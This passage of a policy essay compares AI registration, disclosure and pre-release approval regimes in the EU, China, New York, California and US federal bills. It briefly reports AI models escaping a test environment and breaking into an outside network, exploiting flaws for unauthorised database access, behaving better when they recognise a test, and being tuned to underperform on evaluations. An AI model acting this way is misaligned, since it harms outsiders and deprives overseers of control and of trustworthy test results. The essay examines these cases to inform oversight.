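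The original Act required providers that exempt their own systems to register them anyway. In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. It argued that registration would be a "disproportionate compliance burden" for systems without significant risk (quoted in Fernández Hernández, 2025, *Modificacion del RIA*). The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change because it would weaken accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

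The Commission's argument assumed that providers had judged their systems correctly. The main reason to register these systems is that some providers will misjudge them or claim an exemption to avoid the stricter rules. New York City's hiring law had this problem, because an employer that decided the law did not cover its software left no record of the decision.

The European Parliament and the Council both restored the registration duty, but the final agreement requires less information, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, calls listing these systems in the database "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deleted two items from the entry, which Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* lists as a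 short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the countries where the system is available.

Readers will still see who provides the system, what it is for and which of the four conditions the provider relies on. That is enough to spot an implausible claim, such as a "narrow procedural task" for software that decides who gets a loan. But they won't see the provider's reasoning. The provider must write a full assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask for it, but journalists and rejected applicants have no right to it. Officials will also find it harder to search for exempted systems on sale in their own country.

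The deletion probably saves companies little work, since they could have copied a short summary from the assessment they must write anyway. The outcome is still much better than the Commission's proposal. Authorities can use the database to choose which exemptions to check, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules.

None of this has been tested yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in these fields to 2 December 2027, and the registration duty has little practical effect until then.

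### The US federal reporting duty of 2023

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of safety tests in which experts tried to make the models misbehave. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to disclose them to the department.

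The order required notification but not official consent. The government would have learned a model's test results as well as its existence, which is more useful than a name and address. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reports were confidential, so there is little public evidence of what officials learned from them.

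A new president can revoke a duty created by executive order immediately after taking office. Congress has not enacted a replacement, though members have proposed several bills, and states have acted before Congress.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the compute a developer uses for later modifications. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

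A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York. The statement requires little information, according to the text of the law in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The company must give its names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts for official questions. If it is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more.

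Nothing on this list identifies a model, so New York is creating a register of developers, closer to a company register than to ECHA's register of chemicals. The office can require more information in the statement, presumably including the name and training compute of each model.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially. The company can go ahead once it has filed and paid, because the law sets no waiting period and does not require the office to approve the statement first.

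Large developers also share the full cost of running the regime, which gives New York a more dependable source of money than the EPA has had for reviewing chemicals. The state's AI oversight office is starting small, and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year's penalty is $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The office can add the company's unpaid share of the office's costs, so a company can't save money by staying off the register. The state attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including failure to file the statement, according to the law firm Wiley's guide, *New York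 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The office opened its online portal for company registration on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The more informative documents are separate from the disclosure statement. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. IRMI, a publisher of guides on insurance and risk, notes that companies can black out trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify what they remove, as far as they can without revealing it.

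Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours, and large developers must send it a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Those summaries are confidential, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public will get the list of companies that have filed, the documents those companies publish and, from 2028, an annual report with combined figures on incidents. Officials can share the confidential reports with other agencies. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that they could send the reports to other states securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

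The Act does not require models to pass an official test before release. New York has separately set up a research centre with more than 80 scientists to test advanced AI systems independently. Governor Kathy Hochul argued that the risks were too serious for the state to rely on developers' assurances, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). A proposed second version of the law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

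### California's law without a register

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the RAISE Act, and the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, compared with 72 hours under the RAISE Act. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

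California has no register, which is the largest difference for this comparison. Companies publish documents on their own websites, and the state keeps no list of who must do so. If a company publishes nothing, an outsider may not know whether it is breaking the law or is below a threshold, because developers don't always disclose their training compute. New York's list will only partly solve this problem, since it will omit companies that should have filed but didn't. But it will give officials a starting point, and a company that doesn't file is in effect claiming that it doesn't have to, which officials can challenge.

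The fullest account of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. It also treats several basic questions as undecided, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

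The law's definitions may explain part of the concern about incidents. Singer and colleagues note that during the year, AI models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The duty to report might therefore not cover a model that breaks into a company's database without hurting anyone, even though regulators would want that warning.

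SB 53 also inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law will add annual independent audits from 2028. This spread is evidence that the law succeeded politically, but it doesn't show that models are safer. The report's contributors had reason to study the law closely, but not all of them were detached from it. Some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives reports under the law. California's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and it will combine the figures and leave out company names.

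The first year therefore shows that a state can require developers to publish their safety plans without delaying releases for approval. It does not yet show how accurate those plans are or how often companies depart from them.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who files what, and when | What officials must check first | If officials don't respond | What the public sees | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
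| China, algorithm filing | Influential online services file algorithm details within 10 working days of launch | Whether the papers are complete | The service is already running | A number and a summary | Up to 100,000 yuan and suspended updates |
| China, generative AI filing | Providers of influential public services submit test results before launch | The papers and the model's answers | No launch | The service's name and number | Suspension of the service |
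| China, application registration | Developers of apps that use a filed model register locally | Local check, relying on the model's filing | The applicant waits for a number | The app's name and number | Suspension of the service |
| EU, notification of large models | Developers report models above 10^25 operations within two weeks | Nothing | The developer may proceed | A list of models with systemic risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
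| EU, high-risk database | Providers enter the system's details before sale, in practice from December 2027 | Nothing in the entry | The provider may proceed | Most entries, but not those on policing and borders | 3% of turnover or, for larger companies, €15 million if higher |
| EU, systems their providers exempt | Providers enter the purpose and the condition they rely on before sale | Nothing in the entry | The provider may proceed | The claimed exemption, without the reasons | Fines for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules |
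| New York, disclosure statement | Large developers file their owners and contacts, from January 2027 | Nothing | The developer may proceed after filing and paying | A list of developers | $1,000 a day, and up to $1 million for a first violation |
| California, SB 53 | No register; large developers publish a framework, and a report with each new model | Nothing | The developer may proceed | The published documents, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |

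## The case for an AI model registry and the objections to it

New York will list the companies that build the largest models, while California keeps no list. Two groups of researchers have proposed that governments register each frontier model too. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that AI regulation should begin with registration, because officials knew only what companies chose to tell them. A year later, McKernon and colleagues set out what a registry would contain and how it would run. Gillian Hadfield, who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, co-wrote both proposals.

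### What developers would file

Hadfield and colleagues would have developers describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The developer would keep the model and the data. McKernon and colleagues would add the developer's legal identity and contacts, training compute, a broad description of the model's design, the hardware, security measures, test results, monitoring after release, and which parts of the model are open. Developers should already have most of this information, so filing it should be a small burden.

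A developer would have to file before giving the public access to a model. McKernon and colleagues decided against requiring earlier filing for now, because a developer can't report final compute or test results before training ends, and many experimental models never reach the public. Under this rule, however, a company could use a very powerful model internally without registering it. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, and they want governments to eventually require earlier reports, as the EU's notification rule already does.

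The developer would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. Similar versions could share an entry as a "family", and the developer would report only a name for most new versions. A new version would need another full filing if it exceeded the family's most capable member by about 20 percent in parameters, compute or training data, or if it came out more than two years after the first registration.

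This rule could let small changes accumulate, as they do when the FDA compares each medical device with the one before. If a developer releases four new versions, each using 19 percent more compute than the last, the fourth uses about twice as much as the original (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0), yet none requires a full filing. The twice-yearly update might reveal the growth, but comparing each version with the last one filed in full would be safer.

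Both proposals would keep sensitive information confidential, to protect trade secrets and avoid spreading training methods that others could misuse. But outsiders found many of the faults in other registers, such as overdue trial results and a missing face-recognition system. Officials running a confidential registry would have to find such faults themselves.

### Fines and the ban on unregistered models

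McKernon and colleagues would make businesses check the registry and would also fine developers that don't comply a percentage of their annual turnover. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal for anyone, including individuals and government agencies, to use a model that should have been registered but wasn't. They would also remove a model from the registry if its developer filed deceptive or inadequate information. Combined with the ban, this would let officials take a model off the market for a bad filing, but not for being dangerous.

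The duty on users has a practical flaw, because a missing entry may mean only that the model is exempt. It would work better if sellers had to state in writing that a model was registered or exempt, and paid the fine if the statement was false.

### Four benefits as predictions

McKernon and colleagues claim four benefits for a registry. They set no targets, but each benefit implies a result that a government could measure after a few years.

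| Claimed benefit | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Officials learn about capabilities and risks that developers have not published | Entries repeat what is on the developer's website |
| Enforcement | After an incident, officials quickly identify the model version and the person responsible | Investigators start from news reports and never use the registry |
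| Later regulation | New rules rely on registry data | Legislators copy thresholds from older laws |
| Official expertise | The agency keeps technical staff who find errors in filings | Staff check only that the fields are full |

The prediction that a registry's data will improve later regulation may be the hardest to fulfil, because better data will not help if legislators prefer a familiar number. They have already carried the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 order into the California and New York laws and a federal bill, although researchers have not shown that danger begins there.

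Guha and colleagues agree that registration can give officials information they lack, but they think its value is clearest when officials have a decision to make using that information. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-wrote the 2023 proposal and collaborated on the 2024 one.

A registry could help with enforcement by giving each version of a model a common name, as device identifiers do for implants. If three people report that a model gave dangerous advice, officials need to know whether all three used the same version, who made it and whether it is still available.

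### How a compute threshold misses capable models

Guha and colleagues object that the criteria for registration may not match the risk. McKernon and colleagues respond by using several criteria. A developer would register any model that used at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least 10^14 tokens of training data, or at least 10^12 active parameters (the ones in use at a given moment).

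The extra criteria catch some models that a compute threshold alone would miss. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 150 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations, by the usual estimate of six times parameters times tokens. That is below the compute threshold, but the model exceeds the data threshold.

Training-compute thresholds don't help with a model that improves through better training rather than more training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time, but a training threshold doesn't count the computing power a model uses to answer. OpenAI also released smaller versions, including o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months.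 Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that training the small versions took 10^26 operations.

Even counting the compute is becoming harder. Developers once spent about 99 percent of it on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the rest on later improvements. By 2025, observers put the later share at 10 to 20 percent. If pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations and later training is 1 percent of the total, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25, below the threshold. If later training is 20 percent, the total is 1.125 × 10^26, above it. A law has to specify whether to count later training, failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Otherwise, two honest developers could report different totals for the same work.

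A fixed threshold also goes out of date, covering more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and missing more of the capable ones as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

McKernon and colleagues accept that compute is only a stand-in for capability. They want regulators to keep revising the thresholds and to add capability tests once these are reliable. But if a test result triggers regulation, a developer has a reason not to run the test. Guha and colleagues add that a developer could subtly alter a model so that it fails a test while keeping its abilities. A test can also overstate a model's abilities if the questions were in its training data. Compute is a crude measure, but a developer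 can't lower the amount used in training by making the finished model do badly on a test.

### Registering the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expected frontier regulation to apply to five to ten American companies. Their argument is about regulation in general, but it applies equally to a register.

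This rule would cover o3-mini's developer regardless of the model's size. Officials would not have to recount compute for every new training method, and company budgets change more slowly than models do. Regulators could also ask about dangers that a description of one model leaves out, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems, the theft of a training method, or a company using several models together.

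Spending is also an imperfect measure of danger. A developer that spends $200 million efficiently might build a model as capable as one from a company that spends billions, but the smaller spender would not have to register. Companies could also avoid registration by moving work to affiliates or contractors, unless the law counted their spending together. And a list of developers can't show which version of a model caused an incident.

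A legislature can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately which companies must file and which models they must list. It could require a company to file if its spending passes a threshold or, for smaller spenders, if its compute use does. Each company that files would then list every powerful model it releases or uses internally. This would put small, capable models from large developers on the register without anyone first measuring their danger. A small developer with an efficient model below both thresholds would still not have to file.

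### Evasion, volume and false filings

Companies will design products to avoid a threshold if the rule costs them enough. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell just below the limit, an example Guha and colleagues cite. An AI developer could similarly stop training just short of 10^26 operations. Sometimes this would serve the law's purpose by producing a less powerful model, but better methods could make a model just as powerful with less computation.

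Developers might also put unrelated models in one family to save paperwork. McKernon and colleagues have a good answer, which is to hold every model in a family to the strictest requirements that apply to any member. Grouping a harmless model with a dangerous one would then raise the developer's compliance costs.

Hadfield and colleagues treat evasion partly as a source of information. They expect most law-abiding companies to register, so a company's failure to register would help officials identify it for closer scrutiny. This works only if officials have another way to learn who should have registered. They could start with the chip and cloud companies that supply developers.

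Guha and colleagues also worry that a registry could receive more filings than its staff can read. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, held more than 120,000 of them when they wrote. If one in a hundred had to be registered, the registry would get 1,200 filings from that site alone. The main thresholds proposed by McKernon and colleagues would largely avoid this problem, because they excluded every model released before 2024.

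A further threshold is more likely to cover too many models. McKernon and colleagues would register a model trained with only 10^23 operations if its training data mainly concerned a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if the model could make dangerous work in that field easier. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would reach that level, and many good coding models could make some cyberattacks easier. Officials would need a narrow definition of dangerous ability to keep the number of filings manageable.

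A more serious problem, as Guha and colleagues warn, is that officials may be unable to verify the filings. Both proposals rely on penalties to keep developers honest, but a penalty deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie. Officials could check some entries fairly easily. They could compare reported compute with chip purchases and cloud bills, which should reveal a large understatement, and independent testers could repeat a sample of the developer's tests. The origin of training data is much harder to confirm if officials never see the data.

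Guha and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from clinical trials. Developers would register each safety test, including its data and measure of success, before running it. They could no longer run twenty tests and report only the best five. The change would be inexpensive, and the heart trials suggest that declaring in advance which outcomes will be measured can make reporting more honest.

### The burden on open research

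Much of what the public knows about large models comes from academic research and from models whose weights anyone can download. Guha and colleagues warn that registration could slow this work and favour large companies, leaving officials with less information than before. McKernon and colleagues reply that only a handful of companies can build frontier models, and that regulators should protect smaller organisations if the rules later apply to them.

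The reply is convincing for the filing duty, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It is less convincing for the ban on use. If a foreign company published a model above the threshold and never registered it in the United States, an American researcher who ran the model to look for dangers could be breaking the law under the 2023 proposal. A registry law should therefore exempt research and safety testing from the ban.

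### The register in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a federal register on 23 July 2026, with cosponsors including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any "large frontier developer" had to register. The term covered developers that had trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue. Affiliates' spending and revenue counted toward these thresholds, as did compute from later training.

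Such a company could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement closely resembled New York's and also contained nothing about the company's models. The company had to renew it every year, instead of every two years as in New York, or sooner after a material change. The penalty was $10,000 a day, ten times New York's, which would total $3.65 million over a full year. Even a company that spent just enough on AI to be covered would average about $333 million a year, so a full year's penalty would add about 1 percent to its AI costs.

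The ownership rules also matched New York's, with thresholds of 5 percent for private companies and 50 percent for publicly traded ones, so a developer that listed its shares would disclose much less. The Commerce Department would publish a list of companies that had filed. The bill excluded contact details from that list but did not say whether to include owners, so the public might learn only the companies' names.

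Some frontier developers would not have appeared in the register. A company that spent $300 million a year would have spent only $900 million in three years, too little to require registration. A laboratory with billions from investors but less than $50 million in revenue would not have had to register either. Both would still have had to report serious incidents and publish a report with each new frontier model. Because those reports had to be machine-readable, researchers could have used them to compile a list of models, which the register lacked.

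The bill also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would protect ordinary developers as computing gets cheaper, but officials could not extend the bill to more efficient models below the compute threshold.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version's independent evaluations and its power to block dangerous models but does not mention a register, so it is unconfirmed whether the register survives. It also reports that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. The July bill would have overridden state rules on the same subjects, including those in New York's RAISE Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. If the federal register remains, large developers may have to file nearly the same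 statement in Washington and New York.

### Registration as a step towards licensing

Opponents of AI regulation could reasonably fear that a registry is the first stage of a licensing system. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" where policymakers see a need for licences, such as for models that might manage the power grid. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list rules it could support, including licences, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off switches.

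These statements are compatible, because McKernon and colleagues object to licensing *now*. They argue that safety tests and security standards for AI are still immature, so officials would enforce rules whose effects nobody understood. Licensing would also slow releases, cost more to run and provoke opposition from developers. But this argument weakens as tests improve, and a future government would not have to follow McKernon and colleagues' intentions.

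China offers some support for the fear that registration leads to licensing, since its regulator built the much stricter review of generative AI on top of an earlier requirement to file algorithms. But a government doesn't need a register to start licensing. In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, although Congress has never created a federal register of models. A registry would make licensing easier to run by identifying the companies and models to review. It could also weaken the case for licensing if several years of filings and incident reports showed that lighter rules were working.

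## What approving an AI model before release would require

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his press release as republished by Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval before release. Drug and aircraft regulators have required prior approval for decades, and researchers have studied how far an AI regulator could copy them.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a complete approval process, based mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's process for new types of aircraft. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier models, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product and foresee its harms.

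### From application to deployment

In the *Certified Safe* design, a developer applies before it starts training any model above a large compute threshold. The developer describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will develop, and shows that it has put agreed safety and security measures in place. The regulator then authorises the training. Review starts this early because a thief could copy a dangerous model, or its developer could use it internally, long before release.

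While the regulator monitors the training, it and the developer draw up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one. For example, if the regulator requires that the model not help beginners make a dangerous virus, the developer could compare the plans of volunteers who used the model with those of volunteers who did not. After training, the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the developer receives a "deployment card" with the conditions of release and instructions for keeping the model safe and secure afterwards.

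Developers could complete much of the application today, since they already plan their computing budgets and know roughly what they intend to build. Predicting what the model will be able to do is harder. *Certified Safe* warns that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, and suggests testing partly trained versions to see how predictable their progress is.

Writing the list of requirements is a bigger obstacle. An aircraft regulator can decide how much load a wing must bear and have the manufacturer bend one until it breaks. A general-purpose model has many uses, and nobody can list every way it might do harm. Carpenter and Ezell point out that for some of these harms, experts have no sound basis for estimating a probability. *Certified Safe* lists writing the requirements and designing reliable experiments among the five main challenges it identifies, and urges officials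 and researchers to start on both well before any approval law takes effect.

A regulator could begin by testing for a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This is practical, but approval would then mean only that the model had passed those tests.

### What tests can show before release

Tests of what a model can do give a regulator more reliable evidence of danger than of safety. If a model finds and exploits a flaw in a copy of a company's network, the regulator has strong evidence that it could attack a real one. If the model fails, the regulator learns much less, because users may later find ways to make it perform better.

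Other tests measure whether a model's safeguards hold. Suppose a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, works once in 10,000 attempts. A team that tries 3,000 times has only a 26 percent chance of seeing it work. If users try a million times after release, they should succeed about 100 times. Testers can improve their odds by looking for weak points instead of trying at random, but attackers, who outnumber them, can do the same.

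Even a perfect test score leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a model fails. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests. At a million requests a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they never quite are, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test.

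Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network, though nobody had instructed them to. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) summarises a letter in which five senators described the incident. By 10 September, Anthropic had revealed four hacking incidents of its own, according to a headline in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. These incidents gave developers valuable evidence about how their models behave, but they harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

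Given these limits, a regulator could use tests to catch clearly dangerous models and allow the others to be released in stages. A few hundred vetted organisations might use a model under close monitoring before the public could. The regulator would learn from real use while the developer could still switch the model off. Drug companies similarly test a new drug on small groups before larger ones. However, a few hundred cooperative organisations will not use a model in the same way as millions of members of the public.

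### Whether internal use counts as release

A law that covered only public releases would not have prevented the break-in, which happened when an OpenAI test went wrong. Developers can also use a model for their own coding and research for months before selling it. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal deployment as an example of the first challenge its approval process would face.

A law that covered internal use would need to distinguish it from testing, because a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is safe. One workable line would be when employees start using the model for ordinary work or connect it to systems outside a sealed test environment. Officials would also need a way to detect when a developer crossed that line, because internal use, unlike a public launch, is visible only to insiders. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers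 and better methods of tracking large uses of compute. Evaluators who work inside the company could also help.

### Updates and withdrawal

After releasing a model, developers keep retraining it, changing its standing instructions and connecting it to new tools. Requiring approval for every change would delay fixes to security flaws, but without any further approvals, the model on sale would soon differ from the one approved.

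*Certified Safe* cites the safety of American airlines as evidence that approval works. When the paper appeared, those airlines had recorded only two deaths since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX. It certified the plane in 2017 as a new version of a 1960s aircraft and left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. One crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after new control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

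An AI regulator could face the same two problems: big changes that look small, and checks by people who depend on the applicant. It could ask for a new review whenever a model gained important abilities or tools, and compare it with the last version that evaluators had fully tested. Developers could make urgent safety fixes immediately and report them afterwards.

The regulator must also be able to withdraw approval. This is easy to enforce when a model runs on its developer's computers. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled two models worldwide within hours of a government order. Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so for those models the decision before release is the only one that officials can fully enforce.

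### The federal review of 2026

The US government already runs a narrower review under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark of cybersecurity abilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

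The benchmark measures abilities, so it could catch a small but capable model that a compute threshold would miss. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test. But outsiders can't judge whether the benchmark's threshold is sensible. A model could also be dangerous in biology without doing well on a test of hacking.

A developer can legally decline to take part. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before release. Just Security, an online legal publication, argued that the president could not have created such a requirement without authority from Congress.

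Ten days later, the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreign employees in the United States. According to the senators' letter, the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. After private negotiations, the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

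The legal basis was export-control law, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls a strained fit. The Commerce Department itself has held that potential access to controlled information does not count as releasing it. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. Anthropic might have won in court, but its models would probably have stayed offline while it argued the case.

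According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

Commentators with different politics reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, called the result an involuntary licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the review "voluntary" in name only. Both appeared in June, before the government had finished designing the review. They therefore reveal little about how it works, but they explain why a developer would hesitate to refuse a review.

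The government finished the framework for the review on 1 August but still had not published it in October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with other governments. Developers can't prepare for rules they haven't seen, and Congress can't tell whether officials are applying them consistently.

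The administration added a second set of promises in September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes this as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for standards on internal controls and reviews by their boards. Audits could give officials better evidence, but officials would have no power to act on it because the commitment is only morally binding.

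### Blocking powers in the bills before Congress

The three main federal bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues explain that the bills differ in who would test a model and what it would take to block one.

| Bill | Who would test the model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By withholding the approval needed for release |
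| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By enforcing federal safety standards, or by an order from the Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act requires an affirmative determination, so the developer must wait for a decision. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, officials would have to find a reason to intervene. The FRONTIER approach is quicker for most models, but the government could miss a dangerous one if the verifiers did poor work or officials were slow to read their reports.

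The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest of the three. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as public release, so it is the best suited to accidents like OpenAI's. The regulator could also require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people involved in AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

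Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. *Certified Safe* reports that the compute used to train leading models grew more than fourfold a year after 2017. At that rate, the largest training runs would use eight times as much compute by the time the main rules applied. Until then, the Secretary would have to decide which models to halt without the full testing system.

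According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier bipartisan Senate draft would have combined a power to block unsafe models with a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. It would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three December bills would override a stronger state law.

Anthropic's draft proposal would create a much narrower power, allowing a court to stop a model only for imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring a court order would protect developers from a hostile or careless official, which is a reasonable concern after June. But imminence is hard to prove before release. A model that could help someone build a weapon may threaten nobody until a particular person tries, and by then the developer could no longer recall an open-weight model. A better compromise would let the regulator stop a release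 for a short, fixed period and require a court order for any longer delay.

### Who would do the testing

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that the law should require every AI company, not just those that volunteer, to have independent monitors on site. These monitors could see how the company uses its models internally and speak to the engineers. However, they might come to share the company's outlook, as inspectors who work closely with one firm sometimes do.

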